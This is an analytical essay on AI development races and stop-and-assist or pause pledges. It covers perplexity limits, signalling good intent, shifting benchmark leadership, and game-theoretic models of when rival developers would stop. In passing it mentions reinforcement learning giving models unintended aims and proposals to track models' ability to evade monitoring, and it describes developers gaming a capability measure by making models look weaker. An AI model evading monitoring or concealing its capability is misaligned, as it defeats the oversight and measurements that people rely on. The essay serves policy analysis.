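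The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a rival can't repeat the test without that code. A model may also predict some kinds of text better than others, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark that covers 546 separate domains. Ivanov's results for open-weight models are somewhat reassuring, because scores on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated.

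Twelve days after OpenAI published its loss curve, Anthropic published Claude's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Two of the three leading developers have now disclosed the same kind of measurement, but readers still can't use it to tell which of them is ahead.

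### What perplexity misses

Perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

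Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its log-perplexity before reinforcement learning, adjusted for differences in tokens. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of that rate (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent).

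If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because it would push companies toward reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns about this shift and considers reinforcement learning more likely than pretraining to give models unintended aims. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

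Companies could also manipulate the measure. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler tricks to be harder to catch. Under a common limit, a company wants its models to look worse than they are so that it can continue, whereas under a stop-and-assist clause it wants them to look better, because the leader gets help and the followers have to stop.

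Another problem, according to Larsen and colleagues, is that a company held at a limit can keep discovering better training methods without using them. Developers with identical scores might then be months apart in what they could build if the limit were lifted. The three still support the proposal as part of a wider scheme, and think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies.

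### Judging a rival's values

Followers could agree on who is most capable and still disagree about whom to help. Suppose B and C both know that A is ahead. If B trusts A but C trusts only B, then B stops to help A while C stops to help B. OpenAI's condition that the rival be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" therefore adds another way for pledges to commit followers to helping different rivals.

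Private information distorts this judgment too. A developer knows about its own unpublished safety research and the launches it delayed but learns about its rivals mostly from their announcements and accidents, so each of the three can sincerely believe that it is the most careful.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines actions and statements that might show outsiders that a developer means well. It draws on signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver can only infer from the message. A declaration of good intent is informative only if developers who make it behave better than those who don't.

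Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 90 percent of the careful ones publish safety principles. If 80 percent of careless developers also publish them because it takes little effort, reading a developer's principles should raise an observer's confidence that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If careless developers found the signal so burdensome or hard to fake that only 20 percent of them sent it, confidence would rise to 82 percent.

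OpenAI sent signals of both kinds in November 2026. On November 30, it proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. A developer can endorse that principle without giving up much, and Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Publishing the perplexity record a week earlier was a real sacrifice, since Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. It is better evidence of good intentions, though not conclusive, because a company with good results may also want customers and investors to see them.

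Rosenstock notes that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. This is a difficulty for a stop-and-assist clause, which requires a rival to be both trustworthy and ahead. A developer can most convincingly prove that it is careful by slowing down, but among near-equal developers, a leader that gives up a few weeks may no longer be ahead.

Different audiences can also interpret the same signal differently. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model while helping others fix the vulnerabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The public learns about a danger from a warning like Anthropic's, but competitors also learn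 that the developer has a model capable of finding it.

### Does knowing the ranking make the race safer?

In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a hazard decides whether to publish proof of it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. The proof makes speeding up look more dangerous. It may also make speeding up look more profitable, because hazards are more common in advanced projects and the rival now suspects that it is behind. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often, and the public record understates their progress.

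An example using Ding's formulas shows how this can undermine efforts to reward openness. Suppose half of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up only if the chance that it faces an advanced one is at least 40 percent. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1. Preparing a report lowers a laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 5, with every amount in that range equally likely. If a report is worth 1 to the laboratory, 10 percent of advanced laboratories and 15 percent of the others publish, and the rival speeds up after 25 percent of warnings.

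Doubling the value of reporting doubles both publication rates, but the rival now speeds up after 50 percent of warnings. A discovery becomes four times as likely to lead the rival to speed up. An observer would see twice as many warnings, but the share from advanced laboratories would stay at 40 percent.

Warnings can still be worth having because they let defenders fix the problem. Ding proves that if a laboratory publishes only to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce that risk overall, even after the rival responds. This guarantee can fail if outside rewards give the laboratory another reason to publish. The result would also change if the rival had no hope of closing the laboratory's lead, because learning of that lead would discourage the rival from speeding up.

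*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds a similar dependence on the size of the lead. In its model, competitors trade safety for performance. Learning each other's capabilities can reduce risk when they discover that they are far apart, but can increase it when they discover that they are close.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an estimate of how large a lead must be for full knowledge to be safer than complete ignorance. With three teams, and with the range of capabilities and the enmity both at 0.5, the lead must be more than a third of the range, which happens in about 30 percent of random draws. Near-equal developers are by definition in the other 70 percent.

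The evidence from people is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tentatively links falling behind to unsafe play, with the odds of an unsafe move about 1.34 times as high for each extra step behind. After a player had moved unsafely against a safe rival, the estimate reversed, and being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. Players could follow the race throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have played more safely without knowing their position.

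Naming a leader among near-equal developers may therefore provoke the competition that a stop-and-assist clause is meant to prevent, unless the followers stand down. An evaluator could try to avoid this by naming a leader only when the lead is large. But developers could then infer from its silence that the race is close, even if they don't know who is ahead.

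## What happens when the lead keeps changing hands?

Even an accurate ranking can soon be out of date. A follower that leaves the race for good in favour of today's leader is betting either that the leader will stay ahead anyway or that the follower's help will keep the leader ahead. Recent leaders, which had no such help, have rarely stayed ahead for long.

### First place in 2025 and 2026

First place on the index run by Artificial Analysis changed hands at least five times in the twelve months to November 2026. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and retook it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to the research company FutureSearch. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led by one point, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic was ahead by June 7, when MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 and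 GPT-5.5 at 60.2. Anthropic was also first on September 4 and October 27. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 59 points to 58, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). By November 18, both OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken Google.

Google's position moved the most. On September 3, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth, and that the flagship its chief executive had promised for June still hadn't appeared. By the end of the month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google was back among the top three companies. Carbon took first place four weeks later. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, followed in November and scored only a point more.

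Some of the research that took Google from tenth place to first was done before those eight weeks. Gemini 4 was already in pretraining in July, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Much of Google's fall and rise therefore came from the timing of its releases. If three developers make identical progress and each releases a model every three months, with their releases staggered by a month, first place changes every month even though no developer's progress is ever ahead. A stable ranking can be just as misleading if a follower has overtaken the leader with a model it hasn't released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before deployment lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

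Changes to the index can also affect which model leads. On September 30, Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53. Four weeks later, on a new version of the index, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. First place is also a poor guide to who can use a model. Google opened Carbon only to selected users. Claude Fable 5 took first place on June 10 with a lead of nearly 5 points but was unavailable by June 16, according to Artificial Analysis.

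### Will today's leader still be ahead?

Five changes of lead in twelve months would mean a probability of about 0.4 that the lead passes in any given month. Staggered releases exaggerate the number of real changes, so suppose the true probability is half that, 0.2, and that the lead is equally likely to pass to either of two rivals.

If today's leader is ahead in one month with probability *P*, it is ahead the next month with probability 0.8*P* + 0.1(1 − *P*). The first term is its chance of keeping the lead and the second is its chance of regaining it. Repeating this for *m* months gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7^*m*, which is 0.41 after six months. With only one rival and the same monthly probability of a change, the formula is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.6^*m*, which is 0.52 after six months.

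| Months from now | Leader is ahead, two rivals | Leader is ahead, one rival | Leader is ahead, two rivals, monthly probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 56% | 61% | 38% |
| 6 | 41% | 52% | 34% |
| 12 | 34% | 50% | 33% |
| 24 | 33% | 50% | 33% |

OpenAI's typical trigger for standing down could come 24 months before AGI. That early, the leader of a three-way race is hardly more likely than either rival to be ahead at the end. This calculation assumes that a lead never becomes more secure with time, which may be wrong if the leader's models speed up its own research. But even if the lead had only a 5 percent chance of changing hands each month, today's leader would have a 44 percent chance of being ahead in two years.

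### Withdrawing now or waiting

Suppose A leads B and C with six months to go, and the lead again has a 0.2 probability of changing hands each month. A has a 41 percent chance of being ahead at the end, and B and C have 29 percent each. B now withdraws for good. If C still has a 10 percent chance each month of overtaking A, and A has the same chance of retaking the lead, A's chance of being ahead at the end rises to 63 percent and C's to 37 percent. C has gained about a quarter of the chance that B gave up, though B never meant to help C. If C overtakes A, B's staff and computing power will be with a developer that no longer leads.

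B could instead promise to assist whichever developer is ahead at the time. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that the lead passes between A and C, B should expect to change partners two or three times in two years. B's staff would have learned A's unpublished methods before they moved to C, and A would be very unlikely to agree to that.

B might also prefer to wait. If it holds off until a month before the end, it has a 28 percent chance of being the leader by then, in which case it has nothing to give up. If it is still behind, withdrawing means giving up a 10 percent chance of finishing ahead, instead of the 29 percent chance it would give up today. Economists call this benefit of delaying an irreversible decision until more is known "option value." But A needs B to withdraw early, because a month leaves little time for extra safety work. Both followers have the same reason to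 wait, so a pledge that lets them choose the date will probably take effect late.

### When a small lead makes rivals give up

A lead would last much longer if followers gave up on their own. Economists have studied this in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins a valuable patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that an arbitrarily small head start can make a rival drop out.

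In their first model, two firms do research at the same fixed rate, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. Research is profitable for one firm alone but loses money if both continue until the discovery. Each firm knows how experienced the other is, and a firm that stops can't return. If both carry on, the firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. It will never quit after that, so the later firm has to. The later firm foresees this, so it does better not to start. It stays out, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck, because it can't overtake its rival in experience.

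Fudenberg and colleagues then changed the model in two ways that make leapfrogging possible. In one version, a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent. A less experienced firm may make that invention first, and the former leader may then be the one to quit. Similarly, an AI developer that is behind with current methods could be the first to find a better one.

In the other version, each firm learns what its rival has done only after a delay. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step or two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 2 and two steps cost 12. The leader is three steps from the end and the follower is four. The follower would take two steps and draw level if the leader always took one, but it would quit if the leader always took two, and then the leader would no longer need to hurry.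 In equilibrium, both therefore choose partly at random. The leader takes a single step 32 percent of the time and the follower quits 83 percent of the time, so the follower has about a 5 percent chance of drawing level in that period. A follower that is two or more steps behind always quits. If the firms learned of each other's progress twice as fast, a follower would compete only if it was no more than half a step behind.

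These results imply that developers don't need a stand-down pledge when a small lead is enough to make followers quit. A pledge matters when followers can leapfrog the leader, but keeping it then means giving up a real chance of winning.

AI developers seem to be in the second position, mainly because a developer doesn't have to win the race to make money from it. It can sell a second-best model, and a large company can pay for research out of its other businesses. FutureSearch put Google's best models roughly 15 points behind the leaders in the summer of 2026. Google's parent company had just reported quarterly revenue of nearly $120 billion. Google didn't quit, and by late October it was back in first place. A developer that pauses can also return, at least while it keeps its staff and computing power.

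### How hard rivals compete when they are level

The patent-race literature also deals with how hard firms work while they stay in the race. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two players competing for a prize they can't share, where progress depends only on their efforts. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go. Once these factors settle the outcome, the other player has no reason to spend money competing, so the winner often behaves exactly as it would if it were alone.

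*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the same two economists, models a race in which progress depends partly on luck, so the follower always has some chance of winning. The leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. The follower holds back because, to win, it would have to put in more effort than the leader from then on. If the result carries over to AI, developers would compete hardest when they are nearly equal, and each change of lead would bring two of them level again and renew that intense competition.

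Laboratory evidence supports only part of this. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, but players generally invested more as they progressed, so the theory may not explain the increase. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did find that average effort was highest among tied players. The evidence that close races are intense is therefore stronger than the evidence that laggards become discouraged.

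All of these models have only two firms. With a third, a leader can be far ahead of one rival and level with the other. The models also leave out any disaster that would harm everyone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add such a disaster to a two-firm race and find conditions in which both firms stop.

### Assistance could settle the race

Assistance could end the leapfrogging by putting the leader too far ahead to catch. In the model with delayed information, a follower one step behind still has some chance of catching up, but a follower two steps behind quits. If B's help moves A forward by a step, C may therefore leave without making any promise. This could be better than B withdrawing without helping A, which leaves C as close to A as before. But C would leave only if trailing had become unprofitable, and Google's behaviour in 2026 suggests that a developer can keep going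 even when it is far behind.

The benefit could be large, because the contest for first place causes most of the racing in Gan's model. Removing the contest, while each company still counts only its own share of the danger, closes more than 90 percent of the gap between the probability of catastrophe under racing and under the common rule. Removing it closes less of the gap if companies are first made to count the whole danger, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the first figure falls to 69 percent and the average to 44 percent.

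Helping the leader also makes AGI arrive sooner, unless the leader uses the extra resources for safety. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, a speculative proposal for a body that would broker cooperation between laboratories, also says that sharing computing power and data brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research.

### The race to be ahead at the trigger

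A pledge can also intensify the earlier part of the race. If followers will stand down and help whoever is ahead on a known date, each developer has an added reason to be ahead on that date.

In the earlier race game, the developer that reached AGI first got 10 and the other got 2. Suppose that a third developer would also get 2, that the lead has a 0.2 probability of changing hands each month, and that the trigger comes six months before AGI. Ignoring disasters, without a pledge the developer ahead at the trigger has a 41 percent chance of finishing first and each follower has 29 percent, so being ahead then is worth 0.94 more than being behind. With a pledge that everyone keeps, the developer ahead at the trigger gets 10 and each follower gets 2, so being ahead is worth 8 more, over eight times the difference without a pledge. If the trigger comes two years before AGI, being ahead at the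 trigger adds almost nothing without the pledge but still adds 8 with it.

Firms that are level respond to a bigger prize by racing at full speed for longer. With the costs in the patent-race example, two level firms start taking two steps per period eight steps before the end if the patent is worth 100, and sixteen steps before the end if it is worth 200. A bigger prize also lets followers keep trying from further out, and Fudenberg and colleagues say it makes leapfrogging more likely. But their equations also imply that a follower that would have tried anyway succeeds less often. In the example, doubling the prize cuts the chance of drawing level from 5 percent to 1 percent, because the leader slows down less often and the follower quits more often.

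A developer could also time its releases so that it leads when the pledge is triggered. Suppose a pledge had used Artificial Analysis' ranking to pick the leader. If it had been triggered on October 27, 2026, everyone's help would have gone to Anthropic. One day later it would have gone to Google, and by November 18 to OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer with an unreleased model would have a strong reason to release it just before the deadline, perhaps with less testing than usual.

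OpenAI's trigger is a forecast with no fixed date, which weakens the incentive to sprint for a brief lead. If the trigger is equally likely to come in any of twelve months, a developer that sprints into the lead for one month has only a one-in-twelve chance of being ahead when it comes. But developers can then dispute the date. The leader wants the trigger to come at once, before it loses its place, while the followers want it to come later. Since the forecast depends on judgment, each can find arguments for the date that suits it.

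### AI development as a preemption game

In a preemption game, players would like to wait but move early because they fear someone else will move first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies this idea to AGI deployment. The first of two players to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π, the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other player receives a share *S*. Otherwise, both players suffer the same disaster. A player would rather deploy first than second when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

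Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.5 and a disaster costs each player 100. If the second player gets nothing, each will deploy when the system is worth 20, even though the expected payoff from deploying is negative at that value. A player with no rival would wait until the system was worth 120. Waiting gives researchers time to raise π, but a player that waits may lose the prize.

Developers rush more when they trust their own safety work more than their rivals'. If a player thinks its system has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, it will deploy when its system is worth about 9, rather than waiting until it is worth 20. If three developers each considered themselves the most careful, all three could feel obliged to be ahead when the trigger came.

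Better monitoring helps at first in this model. If a leader can confirm that its rival is a long way from deployment, it can wait. Near the end of the race, monitoring can have the opposite effect, because a follower that sees it is about to lose everything may deploy an unsafe system before the leader is ready. A trigger that took away the followers' chances on a known date could cause the same rush to deploy earlier in the race.

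Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to rush. If the second player receives a quarter of the value, the threshold for rushing rises from 20 to 40, and if it receives half, neither player has a reason to rush. Payments to followers would reduce the pressure under a stand-down pledge too. In the trigger example, if the leader pays 2 to each follower, it keeps 6 and they have 4 each, so being ahead on the day is worth 2 instead of 8. A payment of about 2.35 to each would reduce the difference to 0.94, the same as without the pledge. The developers would have to agree on the payments well before the trigger, while each still thought it might be the one to pay.

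A conditional pause pledge doesn't name a leader, so it offers no prize for being named one. It could still start a smaller race if the pause froze developers' relative positions, since each would want to be ahead when the pause began.

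## When would self-interested developers stop without a binding agreement?

Developers might also stop because continuing is no longer in their interest. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two firms would go if each cared only about its own profits and nobody could enforce a promise. They find that fear of disaster can make both firms stop, provided each can see what the other does and believes the other is willing to stop.

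### When stopping is permanent

The two firms start with equally advanced technology, and each improves it at the same fixed speed until it chooses to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, on the assumption that rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It still earns money from what it has already built. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does.

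While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the probability of disaster per unit of time) depends only on the more advanced technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that stops alone therefore loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the hazard.

Continuing a moment longer raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. The firm wants to stop when the risk of losing them is at least as large as the percentage gain. That gain depends on the rival, so Fudenberg and Koh calculate it as if the rival's technology had frozen at its current level, which is the best case for the firm that continues. The firm won't continue past the date when even this gain no longer justifies the risk, which limits how far the technology goes. The technology advances at least until the date when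 a firm would stop if its rival's technology had stayed at its starting level.

In one of their examples, better technology makes a firm's market more valuable, and the firm's share of that market depends on how its technology compares with its rival's. Progress increases the value of the market at a rate β, and γ measures how strongly technology affects market share. When two firms are level, continuing raises a firm's profits at the rate β + γ/2, which is 0.8 if β = 0.3 and γ = 1. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, it reaches 0.8 at date 3.47. That date is the ceiling, and the floor is date 1.91.

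Both dates are later than the firms would choose together. If they could bind themselves to stop on the same day, neither would gain market share by continuing, so they would compare the hazard with β alone and stop at 1.01. The probability of disaster by then would be 22 percent, compared with 44 percent at the floor and 78 percent at the ceiling. Voluntary stopping is possible in this example, but it can't get the firms close to the result they would both prefer.

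### Why one firm's stop can stop the other

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and one of them stops. Continuing isn't worthwhile for the other firm even when its rival has stopped, so it stops too. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the race instead of handing it to its rival.

Fear of disaster can matter in *Racing to Ruin* because the rival sees a firm stop and responds, so the firm can reduce the danger to itself by stopping first. This fear cancels out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* because a player that waits does nothing to make its rival wait.

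A firm that stops before the ceiling gets a weaker response from the other. If one firm in the example stops at date 2, the other continues until 2.79 to gain market share. It still stops before 3.47, because a firm that already has most of the market has less to gain from further progress. The probability of disaster falls from 78 to 64 percent, but the firm that stopped first stays behind permanently. At these settings, a firm that had to choose its stopping date first would wait until the ceiling, and both would stop there.

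When technology has a much stronger effect on market share (γ above about 1.8), one firm chooses to stop early and the other stops somewhat later, still below the ceiling. This is the closest the model comes to a follower standing down in a leader's favour, and it happens without a promise. Stopping early benefits the follower because it makes the leader stop sooner.

All of this assumes that the danger ends when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists at whatever level the firms have reached. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the danger, so a firm compares its gain from continuing with how fast the hazard is growing. In the example, the hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, which can outweigh a gain of at most 0.4. The gain from continuing is 0.8, so there is no level at which the firms stop. They continue even as the danger rises because firms that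 already face a severe hazard have little future profit left to protect. AI is probably somewhere between the two cases, since someone can steal or misuse a model long after its developer has stopped training larger ones.

### What a third firm does to the ceiling

The model has two firms, but a footnote explains why the argument for the ceiling also works with more. Once all but one have stopped, the last firm wants to stop too. The last two therefore know that either can end the race by stopping, and the same reasoning applies to the last three, and so on.

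The paper calculates the ceiling only for two firms, but its market-share formula extends easily to more. With *n* level firms, each has 1/*n* of the market, and continuing raises its profits at the rate β + γ(1 − 1/*n*). This rate rises with *n* because a firm with a smaller share has more to win from its rivals relative to what it already earns. With the same numbers as before, the rate rises from 0.8 with two firms to 0.97 with three, and the ceiling rises from 3.47 to 3.94.

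The table applies the same extension to firms that withdraw at date 2. None of the three-firm figures comes from the paper.

| Race | Development ends at | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| All firms bound to stop together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Two firms, both continue to the ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |
| Two firms, one withdraws at date 2 | 2.79 | 64% |
| Three firms, all continue to the ceiling | 3.94 | 85% |
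| Three firms, one withdraws at date 2 | 3.60 | 80% |
| Three firms, two withdraw at date 2 | 3.12 | 71% |

When one firm withdraws, the probability of disaster falls by 14 percentage points in a race of two but by only 5 in a race of three, because the two remaining firms are still level with each other. If a second firm then withdraws, the probability falls by another 9 points. The date on which the firms would jointly choose to stop is 1.01 regardless of how many there are, so the gap between what they would agree to and what they would do separately widens as more firms join.

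Most of the increase comes with the third firm. A fourth raises the ceiling to 4.15 and a fifth to 4.26. But a third firm can make a much bigger difference if the hazard doesn't grow. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would stop at once, because the hazard exceeds the 0.8 they would gain by continuing. Three firms would gain 0.97, so there would be no ceiling.

The footnote covers only the ceiling, and only when every firm sees every stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms in their proofs about the floor, who stops first, late news, and mistrust.

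### When news of a stop arrives late

A company can announce that it has stopped training larger models, but rivals may need months to confirm it. This lag makes stopping first less attractive, because the company that stops falls behind until its rivals confirm the stop and respond. If the lag is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of this, the threshold is an average lag of 15 units of time. That is surprisingly long, given that the hazard is 1 per unit and two firms that kept racing would probably not survive the first unit. But a joint stop is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit (if one unit is a year), while racing forever is worth 1.2 times, so a firm does better to stop even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice in time.

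With a shorter lag, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but only after passing the ceiling. They are in a war of attrition, in which each would prefer to stop second because it would gain a little ground before learning that its rival had stopped. Neither holds out for long, since the advantage of stopping second lasts only as long as the lag. The expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the average lag, so the firms stop closer to the ceiling when news of a stop arrives sooner.

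A conditional pause pledge can run into the same difficulty, because it is in effect a promise to stop only after others have. If every developer makes that promise and waits for proof that the others have stopped, none of them will stop first.

### When firms doubt each other

Mistrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger, and that its rival can't tell which type it is. A firm deciding whether to stop therefore has to estimate the probability that its rival is willing to stop at all. With the payoffs of the last example and an average lag of two units, this probability divides into three ranges.

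If a firm puts that probability below 9 percent, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop together immediately and another in which they never stop. Above 17 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race against a rival that will never stop first, which limits the chance that two willing firms race forever. At 50 percent, that chance is at most 4 percent.

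These thresholds are low because racing forever is so bad in the example, and they shouldn't be read as estimates for AI companies. Even when they are met, a rival that is unwilling to stop will keep racing. If each of two firms independently has a 50 percent chance of being willing to stop, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them isn't, and then disaster is certain in this model.

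The gap between 9 and 17 percent still shows that stopping together on a date known in advance takes less trust than stopping first and hoping that the other follows. A pledge that sets a common date therefore requires less trust from developers than one that leaves them to wait for each other.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop together. A firm that is supposed to stop on a common date could instead carry on until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and this is more tempting when confirmation comes quickly. At a trust level of about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average lag before confirmation is three units. Once the lag falls below 2.3, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 0.6. At least when trust is low, improvements in monitoring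 could therefore make matters worse unless they are large.

Nobody has worked out the zones for three firms. As a rough guide, suppose that to stop first, a firm must be 17 percent confident that all its rivals will stop, whether it has one rival or two. If it judges two rivals independently, it needs 42 percent confidence in each, since 0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.17.

### When developers can slow down and speed up again

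The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* depends on stops being permanent, but AI companies can usually resume work after a pause. The paper doesn't cover that case. The threat of restarting might keep the race going past the ceiling, or it might support an earlier stop than either firm would otherwise make.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard depends on how far above it is. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

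A firm's own progress increases its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at a smaller rate β. The firms' choices depend on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this, mutual racing is worth more to them than mutual pacing, so they won't pace indefinitely. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. A hazard above this makes it worthwhile to slow down alone, so all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. (If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, the paper uses an equivalent constant hazard.)

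Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would then prefer to pace. With future profits discounted at a rate of 3, pacing from level positions is worth 0.40 times a firm's current rate of profit, and racing is worth 0.34.

A firm that is slightly ahead could slow down until its rival draws level. If the rival would then keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. If the rival would start pacing once it had caught up, slowing down would be worth 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will join it. The loss from trying is small because the leader can go back to racing as soon as it sees that its rival won't cooperate, which a company that had stood down permanently could not do.

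Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 is too low to support pacing when *g* is 0.5, but high enough to rule out all-out racing when *g* is 0.8. Safety research therefore reduces what a developer gives up by keeping to a safe pace, as well as the danger at a given level of capability.

The starting point also matters, because a leader already far above the safety threshold may keep racing even if the hazard is high. Waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave it exposed to the danger in the meantime. Firms that would race from a late start might therefore pace if they began earlier.

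### How much secrecy can pacing survive?

Between the cutoffs, each firm can pace as long as its rival does and threaten to race forever if it sees the rival stop. This threat sustains pacing if mutual pacing is worth more than mutual racing and each firm sees the other's speed immediately.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* then adds a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which a firm can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the rival can't catch up. The longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium is the one at which secret racing and pacing are worth the same.

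The table applies the paper's condition to the last example, with constant hazards. To give a sense of how long each lag is, the final column shows how much a racing firm would multiply its profits in that time if its rival stood still.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Growth in profits from racing that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 1.5 times |
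| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 3.4 times |
| 1.0 or more | any | any |

Even a short lag in seeing a rival's progress stops firms from pacing when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the hazard is very high, the length of the lag does not matter, because each firm would slow down even if it knew its rival was racing. Transparency about unreleased models therefore matters most when the hazard is between these extremes. Anthropic's rivals did not see results for an internal model from August 2026 until December, and a gap of several months could be too long if the hazard seems moderate.

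The lag may do more harm than it does in this version of the model, where a system creates danger only once its developer deploys it. AI companies already use unreleased systems in their own research, so some of the danger could come before rivals know there is anything to respond to.

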